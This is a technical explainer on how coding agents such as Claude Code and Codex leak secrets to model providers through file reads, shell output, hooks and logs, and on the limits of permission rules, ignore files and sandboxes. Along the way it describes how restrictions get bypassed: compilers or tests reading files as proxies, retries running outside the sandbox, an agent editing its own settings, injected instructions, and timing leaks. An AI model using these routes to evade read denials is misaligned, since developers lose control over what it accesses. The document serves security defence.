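# Keeping secrets from remote model providers when a coding agent reads files

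## How a file read reaches the model provider

A coding agent is a program that writes and repairs software by reading files, running commands and editing code on a developer's own machine. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) notes that such products have reached millions of users. The large language model that decides what the agent does next usually runs on the servers of a provider, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model cannot directly access the developer's disk, so the agent must send the provider, as text, anything the model needs to work with.

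Project folders hold many secrets, meaning values or text that their owners do not want the provider to receive. Some secrets are credentials, which grant access, such as passwords, private keys, tokens, and the API keys that let a program use a paid service. Others are confidential code. Provider exposure occurs when the text sent to the provider contains a secret, whether or not anyone later misuses it.

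### The agent loop

Around the model sits a local program, the harness, which gives the model its tools and carries out its requests. Each request is a tool call, a structured message asking to read a file, run a command or use a service. The harness keeps a running record of prompts, tool calls and results, and this record is the transcript. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle that connects them:

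1. The harness assembles its own instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the developer's message, and sends them to the provider.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, for instance a request to print a certain file.
3. The harness carries out the call on the developer's machine.
4. The harness appends the call and its output to the transcript.
5. The harness sends the transcript to the provider with the next request, and the model chooses its next step.

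The cycle runs until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it. A session can go through hundreds of rounds.

Step 3 is entirely local, and the secret leaves the machine at step 5. A developer who approves a file read therefore also approves sending the contents to the model provider.

In step 5, the harness resends the whole conversation with each request because the model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes the repair of one failing test, in which the model reads the test, reads the code under test, makes an edit and reruns the test. That takes five requests, each containing the whole conversation up to that point. OpenAI offers an option that lets a program refer to an earlier response instead of resending the history, but as of January 2026 Codex did not use it, partly to support customers whose terms forbid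 OpenAI to retain their data. The option would reduce network traffic but would not protect a secret, since the provider would then have to store the earlier text itself.

For *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model*, the independent researcher 0xkato pointed Codex at a local server that saved each request and returned a scripted reply. A 16-character prompt produced a 42,980-byte request, nearly all of it Codex's own instructions and tool descriptions. He had also planted five files containing unique markers, including a fake .env, the plain-text file in which many projects keep the passwords and keys that their software loads at start-up. The first request contained none of the files' contents, and a folder listing added only their names. After Codex explicitly read the fake .env, the next request included its contents, and the request size rose from 45,846 to 46,250 bytes.

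The version of Codex he tested sent what it had read rather than the whole project. Because the model's replies were scripted, the recording doesn't show how often a real model would open a .env. Other agents may also behave differently. Sonar, a company that sells code-scanning tools, relays a security researcher's finding that xAI's Grok Build agent uploaded developers' entire Git repositories to cloud storage, including a fake key planted in a .env, and this kind of upload bypasses the loop.

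### Routes into the transcript

The most obvious route is the harness's read tool, which returns a file's text. In Claude Code, a developer can also attach a file by typing its name after an @ sign, which sends the file's contents with that message, before the model has requested anything. Search tools are a slightly less obvious route. Claude Code's content search returns only the paths of matching files by default, but Anthropic's *Tools reference* also describes a mode that returns the matching lines. In that mode, a search for the name of a password variable can return the line that holds the password.

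The shell can expose much more than the read tool. Through it the model can run any program the developer could run, and the harness appends the program's output to the transcript. The program may have opened a dozen files without any call to the read tool. Test suites print configuration when they fail, and build tools print environment variables. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from its own audit of agent session logs, in which a debugging command listed the running processes and one process had an API key written into its command line as a fallback value. The listing entered the transcript with the key and stayed there in later turns. Nobody had asked for a credential or opened a file that was supposed to contain one.

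Harnesses limit how much output they pass on. Claude Code includes a successful command's output up to roughly 30,000 characters, and replaces anything longer with a short preview and the path of a saved file. Codex cuts very long output down to its beginning and end. These limits save space but do little to protect secrets, because a key is only a few dozen characters long and a program that prints its settings at start-up puts them at the start of its output, which the harness keeps.

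Program logs can reach the model as files, as shell output, or as a continuous stream. Claude Code has a monitoring tool that runs a command in the background and feeds each new line of output to the model. If a monitored server writes a token to its log an hour later, the token enters the transcript without a new read request for anyone to approve.

Tool servers are separate programs that give the model more tools, such as database queries or another way to read files. Most connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Their results join the transcript like any other result, but the harness's protections may not cover these tools. For example, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, an operating-system boundary around commands, applies only to Codex's own shell tool.

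Hooks can send data to the provider without the model calling a tool. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set moment, such as when a session starts or the user submits a prompt. According to Anthropic's hooks reference, Claude Code adds the script's plain-text output to the model's input on several of these events. A start-up script that prints the environment for debugging will therefore send it to the provider every time. Instruction files are also sent without a tool call. Codex loads project notes from files named AGENTS.md at launch, and when 0xkato put 250 markers in one, all 250 appeared in both of the requests he recorded. A database password stored there for the agent to use would be sent with the first request.

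### Why .gitignore stops none of this

A .gitignore file lists the files that Git, the version-control program, should leave untracked. Developers usually include .env so that nobody accidentally commits it to a shared repository. Listing a file there does not by itself stop an agent from reading it, though it is natural to assume that it does.

But apart from Git, programs follow .gitignore only if their developers chose to support it. The operating system doesn't enforce it, so any process running under the developer's account can open an ignored file like any other. Even within Claude Code, tools treat ignored files differently. The tool for finding files by name disregards .gitignore by default, while the content search skips ignored files unless the model supplies the path directly. Skipping them keeps build debris out of search results but doesn't block access to them. Shell commands,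 tool servers and hooks are not generally required to check .gitignore. In 0xkato's recording, the ignored file and the ignored log both appeared in later requests as soon as Codex had read them.

### One read, thirty-seven requests

A turn is one request and the model's reply. If the model asks to read .env in the third turn of a 40-turn session, the harness reads the file and appends its contents to the conversation, so all 37 requests from 4 through 40 include them. The fake .env in 0xkato's test added 404 bytes, so 37 copies would total about 15 kilobytes.

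The first of those 37 requests is enough to expose the password to the provider. Each of the other 36 gives systems along the way another chance to log it. Companies often route agent traffic through their own gateway or a third party's, and Sonar warns that gateways frequently keep prompts in plain text. If the developer removes the password from the file at turn 10, the agent still resends it, because the earlier read stays unchanged in the history, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* makes clear. Reopening the session later sends the conversation again. Clearing the conversation or rewinding to a point before the read stops the resending.

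Prompt caching lowers the price of sending the same text repeatedly, but Claude Code still sends the full text each time. When a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the computation it has already done for that part. Anthropic charges a tenth of its normal input price for text it finds in the cache. Whoever serves the model, either Anthropic or a cloud host such as Amazon, keeps the cache, and its entries expire after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the setting. Once a secret is in the conversation, caching therefore adds one more short-lived copy on the provider's side.

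Compaction shortens the history. When the transcript nears the limit on how much text the model can take in at once, the harness replaces it with a summary. To get that summary, the harness must first send the whole transcript once more. If this happens after turn 20 of the example, the .env has already been sent in 17 requests (4 to 20), and the summarizing request is the eighteenth to include it. In 0xkato's forced test of compaction, the summarizing request was 68,375 bytes and the next request was 42,646 bytes, with the raw tool output gone.

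A secret can survive compaction if the summary includes it. Claude Code's summaries keep "key code snippets", according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, and these could well include a line with a database address and its password. When Codex runs against OpenAI's own servers, compaction replaces the old conversation with an encrypted item that the developer cannot read, so the developer may have no way to check for the secret. Barazany's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine*, an account of the program's source code, also describes a lighter measure. The harness has the server drop particular old tool results, which the provider has already received, and leaves the local messages unmodified.

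Subagents, which are helper agents with their own conversations, also reduce the number of copies. If a subagent reads the .env file, only its final answer returns to the main transcript, but its own requests still send the file's contents to the provider.

### Who ends up with the secret

A secret can reach the provider, an attacker or the public, and a control that stops one route may not stop the others. The provider receives the secret when the agent loop works as designed. An attacker gets it through exfiltration, which means sending a secret to a third party who should not have it. The public can get it when, for example, someone commits a key to an open repository or publishes it inside a software package.

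A secret can be stolen without appearing in the transcript. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a project with a malicious dependency, whose build script silently reads the developer's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. Such a script could send the key to its author without printing anything, so a filter on the transcript would miss the theft. A firewall that let the agent's machine contact only the provider would block that theft, but the provider would still receive any secrets in the transcript.

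A secret exposed to one recipient can still reach others. Claude Code saves each message and tool result in a plaintext file in the developer's home directory, so a password it reads from .env is then stored in a second place on disk where malware could find it. Providers can also leak data. Xia and Park mention a 2023 ChatGPT fault that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

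Xia and Park treat the provider as an honest-but-curious party, an assumption borrowed from cryptography. Such a party follows the protocol but may try to learn whatever it can from the messages it receives. Here, that means the provider runs the model correctly but may keep the prompts, tool outputs and transcripts that reach it. Making this assumption means not relying on a provider's contractual promises about retention and training, without accusing any company of breaking them. Encrypting the connection does not help against this party, because the encryption ends at the provider's servers, where the model needs the readable text. A malicious provider would be harder to defend against, since it could return tool calls designed to fetch more files.

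An owner's options after exposure depend on the kind of secret. If it is a credential, the owner can issue a new one and revoke the old one. Sonar correctly objects that this leaves months of old prompts in logs the owner cannot search, but a revoked credential in those logs no longer grants access. The more serious weakness is that the owner has to know about the exposure, which produces no error or alarm. Revocation also does not undo whatever someone did with the credential beforehand.

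A company can revoke a leaked password, but it cannot revoke confidential information such as an unpublished algorithm or a customer's name. Sometimes a file's name alone reveals confidential information. Xia and Park give the example of a path ending in legal/layoff_bob.pdf, which a simple folder listing would send to the provider. An agent rarely needs to know a password, only that the program using it works, so a placeholder or a trusted intermediary might be enough, whereas an agent asked to repair a confidential algorithm has to read it.

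## What access-control theory says a read restriction can guarantee

Forbidding the agent to read a file keeps the file's secrets out of the transcript only if no program that is allowed to open the file passes its contents on to the transcript. Access control, the branch of computer security that covers such rules, governs who may open a file. Whether the provider receives the contents depends on where they go after the file is opened, which is the subject of information-flow control.

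### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, is that a program should have only the access its task needs. This limits the damage an error can do and leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. An agent correcting a spelling mistake on a web page needs the page and perhaps a browser to preview it, but in the usual set-up it can also open the developer's SSH key and any database password stored on the machine.

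Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because nobody knows in advance exactly what its task needs. A developer who asks why logins are failing can't list the relevant files, since finding them is part of the task. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who violates one should check whether the violation matters.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every protected object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. A harness that checks its read tool but runs start-up hooks unchecked does not meet this requirement. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving the result of a check for later use, because authority may change in the meantime. A developer who approves a test command for a whole session relies on such a saved result, and the agent may have rewritten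 the tests by the second run.

A read restriction also needs protection from changes. They wrote that finding out whether a user called O'Hara could gain access to a file requires asking whether he may change the file's access settings, then whether he may change who can change them, and so on. An agent that can edit its harness's settings may be able to lift its own read restriction.

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also recommends fail-safe defaults, which means denying access unless there is a reason to grant it. If someone leaves a needed file off a list of permitted files, a legitimate task fails and the developer soon hears about it. With a list of forbidden files, the agent reads the file that someone forgot to list, and probably nobody notices. A rule that blocks files named .env has this weakness, because it doesn't protect a password in a configuration file with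 another name.

### An agent with its user's authority

For each file, most operating systems keep an access control list, or a simplified version of one, that records which accounts may read or change the file. On a developer's laptop, the editor, the compiler and the agent all normally run under the developer's account, so the list has no separate entry for the agent. Access that a program has merely because it runs under a user's account is called ambient authority, and every program the agent starts inherits it.

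Broad authority is particularly risky in a program that takes instructions from several places, as Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) note in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he calls "nearly true" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

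Hardy explains why checking file names would not have fixed this. If the compiler had refused to write outside the user's directory, it would have blocked legitimate requests. It couldn't refuse to write to the system directory either, because some users were entitled to write there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. A check for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files unprotected. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own license, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

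A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its access on behalf of a party who lacks it. A coding agent becomes one when it reads a downloaded file containing a stranger's instructions and carries them out with the developer's access. The same thing can happen without an attacker. If the harness forbids the agent to open a file but lets it run a compiler that can, the compiler may read the file for the agent. Hardy's compiler destroyed data, while this one would disclose it, but the operating system allows both actions because the compiler has the access.

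### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may have access to the object it names. The ticket both identifies a file and authorizes access to it, whereas with access lists a program supplies only the file's name and the operating system looks up whether the account may use it. The Tymshare compiler would have held its own ticket for the statistics file, and each user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have given the compiler one.

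Unix file descriptors are close to this. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Another program can't use the file just by guessing that number. Lecture slides from UT Austin, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, rework Hardy's example with descriptors, so that a launcher with limited access opens the debugging file and passes only the descriptor to the compiler.

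Access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, even though both can be seen as lists of permissions, one arranged by file and the other by program. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) proves this by modeling both in a programming-language setting. For an agent, the practical difference is that a capability can be given to one program for one task. Researchers have begun to build this into agents. For example, *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses file paths that act as capabilities.

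Capabilities help only where they replace ambient authority. Hardy warned that systems that added them to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. An agent would have this problem if its read tool required a ticket but its shell could open anything in the developer's account. Capabilities also do not control what happens to data after a program has legitimately read it. If the agent holds a ticket for a confidential source file, the harness will send the contents to the provider, as it would under an access list.

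### Deciding by program

Type enforcement lets the system give different access rights to two programs running under the same account. Boebert and Kain proposed it in 1985, in a paper reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989). Each running program belongs to a domain and each file has a type, and a table lists what each domain may do with each type. The system refuses any access that the table omits, so an auditor can check the policy by reading the table. A second table lists which domains may start programs in which other domains. A program that starts in a new domain gets that domain's rights instead of its caller's.

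For a project with confidential source code, a minimal table might look like this:

| Domain | Ordinary source | Protected source | Build output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read and write | no access | read |
| Compiler | read | read | write |

Type enforcement can let an agent start a compiler that opens files the agent itself may not open. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, wanted this rule for a fluid-flow program containing unpublished models. Linux supports type enforcement through a component called SELinux, but Roy notes that loading a policy requires administrative control of the machine.

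The weak point of the table is its last column. The compiler may read protected source and write build output, which the agent may read, so the agent's access to the source depends on what the compiler writes there. Boebert and Kain dealt with a similar problem in their main example, a program that stamps the classification level on each page of a document before printing. To prove the arrangement secure, they had to show that nothing could bypass the program or alter a stamp afterwards, and that the program applied the right stamp. The table could rule out bypassing and tampering by outside programs, but somebody had to examine the stamping program itself to show that it worked correctly.

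In the agent's case, one would have to prove that the compiler never reveals protected source in its output. Ordinary compilers can reveal it because they quote faulty lines in error messages, and some have modes that print whole files.

### Deciding by purpose

The developer wants to permit reading for some purposes only. The compiler may read the file to build the program, but nothing may read it to show it to the model. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun and Li, 2008) develops this idea for customer records, where a privacy policy might permit billing and forbid marketing. Each piece of data carries a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones, and the system compares the purpose of each access with both sets. A prohibition overrides a permission.

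Labeling a file is easy, but determining why a program is opening it is difficult. Byun and Li consider three ways to do this. One is to ask the requester, which is simple but depends entirely on the requester's honesty. In a coding agent, the model would supply the purpose, and it could supply the wrong one if it were mistaken or manipulated. Another is to register each application in advance with a fixed purpose. This suits a program that does one job but fails for complex applications that use data for several purposes. Build tools and test runners are also hard to register this way because what they do depends on the project's files.

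The remaining way is to infer the purpose from the circumstances. If a shipping clerk looks up a customer's address in a shipping application during business hours, the purpose is probably shipping. Byun and Li considered it hard to infer purpose both accurately and efficiently. It may be even harder with a coding agent, because the same file read can be both a legitimate use and an exposure. When an agent opens a database configuration to diagnose a failed connection, it is doing its job, but its harness also sends the password to the provider.

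In Byun and Li's system, users state a purpose, which the system checks against their roles. It might, for example, let certain marketing staff use data for service announcements between 9 am and 5 pm. The check is useful because employees don't control their own role records. But a coding agent acts in the developer's role, so the check would approve anything the developer may do. Roy adds that the agent writes the command line, so it supplies every attribute a permission rule examines. Byun and Li explicitly leave information flow aside, so their system approves access to data without tracking where the data goes next.

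### Why blocking the read tool fails

Suppose a harness refuses every attempt to open a password file with its read tool. The passwords can still reach the provider if the agent is allowed to run a program that can open the file and the harness adds the program's output to the transcript. A test suite that prints its database settings when it fails is one such program. Roy calls a compiler in this position "a reader by proxy". None of these steps breaks the rule, because the rule covers only the read tool.

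A longer list of forbidden programs does not solve the problem. Writing programs is a coding agent's job, so the program that opens the file could be one that the agent wrote a minute ago. To close the route, the developer has to remove one of the three conditions, and each removal has a cost:

- If the agent may not run programs, it can't build or test its own work.
- If the programs it runs can't open the file, the secret is safe from this route, but software that needs the file will not work. This is often acceptable for a password, because many tests can use a fake one. It is not acceptable for source code that the compiler must have.
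- If the harness withholds the programs' output, the agent can't see what went wrong. The harness must also withhold any files they write, since a program could copy the secret into a log that the agent may read.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program can't release it. A developer who keeps using the program and lets it read the file needs confinement, which a read restriction doesn't provide.

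### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published a much stronger standard, called noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first does can affect what the second later sees. An agent meets this standard if its transcript would be the same whatever the secret's value.

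One can picture this as running a session twice. The developer's prompt, the other files, the timing and the model's random choices are identical, and only the secret differs. If *T*(*s*, *x*) is the transcript that results from secret *s* and all other conditions *x*, noninterference requires that

*T*(*s*, *x*) = *T*(*s*′, *x*)

for every pair of possible secrets *s* and *s*′ and for all conditions *x*. The definition doesn't mention tools, commands or file names, so it covers every route, including ones that nobody has thought of. It also covers disguised copies. A transcript that contains the secret in encoded form, or merely its length, will differ between the two sessions.

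A developer can achieve noninterference by keeping the secret away from everything the agent can run or read. If the agent works on a separate machine with a fake password, and nothing there depends on the real one, the transcript can't depend on the real one either. But the agent then can't learn anything that depends on the secret. If the secret is a confidential algorithm, this rules out nearly all useful feedback, because test results and compiled programs vary with the algorithm.

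Passwords are easier to protect. Suppose a trusted service logs in to a database and tells the agent only whether the login worked. Changing the password in the service's settings but not in the database makes the login fail, which changes the transcript, but changing it in both places leaves the transcript the same. The agent therefore learns whether the stored password is current, which is rarely confidential, but nothing about the characters in it.

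### Counting what an answer reveals

Where noninterference is too strict, the alternative is bounded disclosure, in which permitted outputs may reveal a limited amount about the secret. Roy takes this approach, letting the agent receive error messages and compiled code but not the protected files themselves. Whether this is safe depends on how much each output can reveal.

Information theory measures that amount in bits. A secret that is equally likely to be any of *N* values holds log₂ *N* bits, and each leaked bit halves the number of values still possible, on average. In lecture notes from Aarhus University (2025), the initial uncertainty equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. If the secret completely determines the output, the output can reveal at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, according to slides from École Polytechnique.

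A service that answers only "pass" or "fail" has two possible outputs, so one query reveals at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With *n* queries there are at most 2ⁿ different sequences of answers, and together they reveal at most *n* bits. This holds even if the agent chooses each query in light of the earlier answers. The bound means very different things for a short PIN and a long key:

| | Six-digit PIN | Random 128-bit key |
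|---|---|---|
| Possible values | 1 million | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Information | about 20 bits | 128 bits |
| Pass/fail answers needed with the best questions | 20 | 128 |
| Average pass/fail answers when guessing single values | about 500,000 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Error messages needed if one quotes the secret's line | 1 | 1 |

The best questions split the remaining values in half. An agent that can ask whether the PIN is below 500,000, and then below 250,000 or 750,000, will have it after 20 answers. After 20 answers about the key, 108 bits remain unknown, which is still too many to guess. But a service that allows 100 such questions a day would reveal the PIN on the first day and the key on the second. The one-bit-per-query bound therefore protects a secret only if something also limits the total number of queries.

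If the service accepts only complete guesses, each answer usually reveals far less than one bit. A rejected guess at the PIN eliminates one value in a million, or about 0.0000014 bits, while an accepted guess reveals the whole PIN. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, 2005) uses a password checker to illustrate how difficult it is to define how much information flows. How much the agent can learn therefore depends heavily on who writes the questions. A fixed login check limits the agent to single guesses, but an agent that can write its own tests and have them run where the secret is readable can ask any question about it.

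The count must include everything the agent can observe. Suppose the service compares a six-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. If the agent can measure how long each answer takes, it can tell how many leading digits are right. It can then find the PIN in at most 60 tries, 10 for each digit, instead of the half a million it would need on average without the timing.

An average can also understate the risk. A faulty service might print the whole key for one key in eight and the same fixed message for all the others. It would leak only about 16 of the 128 bits on average, but one owner in eight would have the whole key exposed. Counting the possible outputs bounds the leak at 125 bits, which reflects that risk better.

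Compiler messages reveal much more than pass/fail answers do. A quoted line of 80 printable ASCII characters, with 95 possibilities for each, can carry up to about 526 bits. A 128-bit key written in hexadecimal takes 32 characters, so a single message can contain all of it. Real code is more predictable than random characters, so a typical line carries less than the maximum, but it can still expose a password. For confidential code, the number of bits is a poor guide to the harm, since one short line may contain the formula that the owner wanted to protect.

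Roy considers putting the protected files under a separate account, where a trusted service would run the build and filter what it returns to the agent. If the service returned only pass or fail, the agent would lose the error messages it uses to correct its code, but returning those messages would also return the lines they quote. He concludes that this arrangement suits protected files that are stable and separate from the code the agent is editing. If the protected files are under development, the agent could no longer edit, build and fix them in a cycle, which was the reason for using an agent.

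## What shipped permission rules, ignore files and sandboxes cover

The controls that come with an agent need only a few lines in a settings file, so they are easier to set up than a second account for builds. Zhong and colleagues sort these controls into three kinds. Policies on built-in tools set which files the harness's own read, edit and search tools may touch. Filters on shell commands compare the text of each command with a list of patterns, and the harness then runs the command, refuses it or prompts the developer. Sandboxes use the operating system to limit which files a command can reach while it runs. Most vendors call the first two kinds permission rules.

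Most of what follows comes from vendors' documentation and analyses of configuration files. These sources show what a control can be configured to do, but not how often it fails in daily use or how often an agent would take a route it leaves open.

### Defaults in six harnesses

Zhong and colleagues compared the controls in six widely used harnesses:

| Harness | Built-in tools outside the project | Rules users can add for built-in tools | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
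|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | ask first | by path or tool | about 150 | off until enabled |
| Codex CLI | ask to read, may not write | none | 120 | on, with fallback |
| OpenCode | ask first | by path or tool | 10 | none |
| Gemini CLI | no access | by tool only | 75 | off until enabled |
| Cursor | full access | best-effort blocklist | none | on, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | no access | none | 122 | off until enabled |

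"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. The Codex row is out of date, since OpenAI now documents rules that deny reads by path. Zhong and colleagues are the only source for the OpenCode and Gemini CLI rows, which may also be out of date if later releases changed those tools.

All six harnesses let their built-in tools read project files without asking, though some ask before writing. A .env file normally sits in the project folder, so an agent with default settings can read it and send it to the provider without showing the developer a permission prompt.

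The number of default shell rules is a poor measure of how well a tool protects secrets, because the rules mostly separate commands that change something from commands that don't. Claude Code has a built-in set of read-only commands, including the usual ones for printing a file, and Anthropic says it normally runs them without a prompt in every mode. Codex has a stricter approval setting for untrusted commands, but even there it automatically runs reads classified as safe. Allowing reads makes sense when the goal is to prevent deleted files, but reading a secret is enough to expose it to the model provider.

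Anthropic has made at least one exception, and Claude Code now asks before listing running processes in a way that could print their environment variables. An ordinary process listing still runs without a prompt. In the case Xia and Park found in their session logs, such a listing exposed a key because the key was part of a process's command line.

Policies on built-in tools have a different gap, since they don't cover the programs that the shell runs. Zhong and colleagues note that some researchers now favor agents with a shell and almost no other tools. Such a policy would protect very little in those agents.

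### Ignore files

Some products have their own ignore file or a similar list of excluded files, but the agent won't necessarily follow it. Anthropic states that a .claudeignore file has no effect in Claude Code and tells users to move its entries into read rules.

Cursor supports a .cursorignore file, but the file doesn't restrict the whole agent. According to Cursor's documentation as of October 2026, quoted by Roy, the agent's terminal and tool servers cannot block access to the listed files. GitHub's content exclusion keeps named files out of Copilot's code completions and chat, but according to the GitHub documentation Roy quotes, neither Copilot CLI nor the agent mode of Copilot Chat in code editors supports it.

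A company that set up content exclusion for completions loses that protection when its developers switch to agent mode. The exclusion list still works for completions, so the developers may not notice.

### Read rules and the sandbox in Claude Code

Claude Code has the most thoroughly documented controls of the six. A developer can write a rule that denies reads of a path. Anthropic says this rule applies to the built-in read tool and, on a best-effort basis, to the search tools, files attached with an @ sign, and text shared by a connected code editor. It also stops the agent from editing the file. In the shell, it covers file commands that Claude Code recognizes and, since version 2.1.257, files redirected into a command as input.

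A rule that blocks reading a file doesn't cover a command that searches the whole folder without naming the file, or a script that opens the file itself. Lecture slides on agent permissions from UT Austin say such a rule can't even stop a plain shell read of an SSH key. But according to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, it can if the shell command is a recognized one, so advice about these rules goes out of date quickly.

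A rule can also look correct but fail to protect the intended files. Claude Code accepts a rule that names the content-search tool and a path, but never applies it to searches, because only rules for the read tool count. The meaning of a leading slash also depends on where the rule is written. In a developer's personal settings, a read rule for /secrets protects a folder of that name inside Claude Code's settings directory, not the one in the project. In the sandbox settings, /secrets means a folder at the root of the disk.

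Claude Code supports mods, a type of plugin that runs its own code inside the harness. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse if the machine has neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login.

The sandbox applies to shell commands and every program they start, whatever the command text looks like, so a script that opens a forbidden file gets an error from the operating system. But the sandbox is off by default. Even when on, it lets commands read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. It has no built-in list of credential files to block, so the developer has to name each one. The same settings can also give commands a placeholder instead of the real credential.

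The sandbox has no effect on the harness's own file tools. Anthropic writes that "A denyRead entry doesn't stop the Read tool", where denyRead is the setting that lists the forbidden paths. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a guide for its staff and students, says the most common mistake is assuming that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

Claude Code adds the paths in its read rules to the sandbox's forbidden paths, as Anthropic explained in May 2026, but it doesn't turn the sandbox's forbidden paths into read rules. If the sandbox is enabled, a single read rule therefore restricts a file for both the read tool and the sandbox. A restriction written only as a sandbox setting doesn't stop the read tool from opening the file.

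Even when the sandbox is on, hooks, local tool servers and various helper programs run outside it with the developer's full access. The sandbox isn't available on native Windows. On other systems, Claude Code runs commands without it if a required component is missing, unless the developer has configured it to exit instead. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine. This protects a secret only if the developer leaves it out of that environment.

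### One .env file

Suppose a project's only .env file holds a database password, and a developer using Claude Code considers three ways to protect it. In this table, "open" means that the password enters the transcript if the tool or program prints it.

| Route to the password | Read rule, sandbox off | Sandbox denial, no read rule | Read rule, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in read tool | blocked | open | blocked |
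| Recognized file command in the shell | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Test program that opens .env itself | open | blocked | blocked |
| Hook or local tool server that opens .env | open | open | open |
| Old commit that contains .env | open | open | open |

With the read rule alone, the agent can't open the file directly, but a failing test can still print the password into the transcript.

With only the sandbox denial in place, the operating system stops every shell command, including the test suite, from opening the file, but the model can still request it through the built-in read tool. That tool is the simplest way to get the password, and Anthropic lists it among those that need no approval inside the working directory.

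Using both closes these routes, but then the tests can't load the password and may fail. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can ask to run it again outside. In manual mode, the developer sees a prompt that marks the command as unsandboxed. But the developer may already have saved a rule that always allows the test command. Anthropic says that such a rule also approves the retry, so the tests run outside the sandbox with no prompt, load .env and perhaps print the password.

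A strict setting turns these retries off. The developer then needs another way to make the tests work, such as a fake password and a local test database.

If somebody committed .env before adding it to .gitignore, Git still stores the old contents in its .git folder, even after a later commit deletes the file. Neither the read rule nor the sandbox denial covers that folder, and blocking all of it would stop the agent from examining past changes or making commits. Changing the password is easier and makes the old copy useless. Confidential source code can't be changed in that way, so its owner would have to keep it in a separate repository that the agent can't reach.

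### Read denials in Codex

Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands in a sandbox where they have no network access and can write only in the workspace, which consists of the project and temporary folders. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, still listed the same basic defaults in September 2026.

Those defaults protect secrets better from theft than from exposure to the provider. Without network access, a malicious build script can't send a stolen key to an attacker, but the harness still sends the transcript to OpenAI.

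The default restrictions also apply mainly to writing. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (2026), a practitioner's guide, explains that the standard sandbox modes let commands read files across the disk unless someone adds a rule to block it. It says that version 0.125, released in April 2026, added the ability to deny reads by file pattern. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes the current form of the feature, still in beta, in which a named profile lists the paths that commands may read, may write or may not access.

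The patterns match file names and locations, not contents. OpenAI's sample pattern covers files whose names end in .env, so .env.production needs another pattern, and a config.yaml that contains a password needs a third. On Linux and Windows, Codex may have to search for matching files before it starts the sandbox, and a setting limits how many folders deep it searches. A .env file below that depth may remain readable. Raising the limit covers more files but makes the sandbox start more slowly.

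Passwords in environment variables need a separate setting. The practitioner's guide describes a filter that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before a command runs. The filter would miss DATABASE_URL, which often includes a password, unless the developer adds that name.

According to OpenAI's documentation as of July 2026, profiles also do not combine with the older sandbox settings, and Codex normally follows the older settings if they appear in any configuration file it loads. The "hardened" sample configuration in *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* contains both. If a developer copied it into a version that follows the July rules, Codex would not enforce its long list of denied files.

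Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* similarly warns users that they can't yet prevent Codex from reading files. It acknowledges that OpenAI documents a setting for this, but found in April 2026 that Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of configuration. Conflicting settings could explain this, as could a version released before the feature worked. OpenAI has since changed the feature, so the report is weak evidence about current versions, but it is a good reason to test a denial with a fake secret before trusting it. Codex includes a command that runs a program under its sandbox to show what the sandbox blocks.

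That test should include every way the agent can read, since OpenAI says profiles govern sandboxed local commands. App connectors, tool servers and commands the developer has approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls. Zhong and colleagues also list a built-in file reader in Codex that is separate from the shell.

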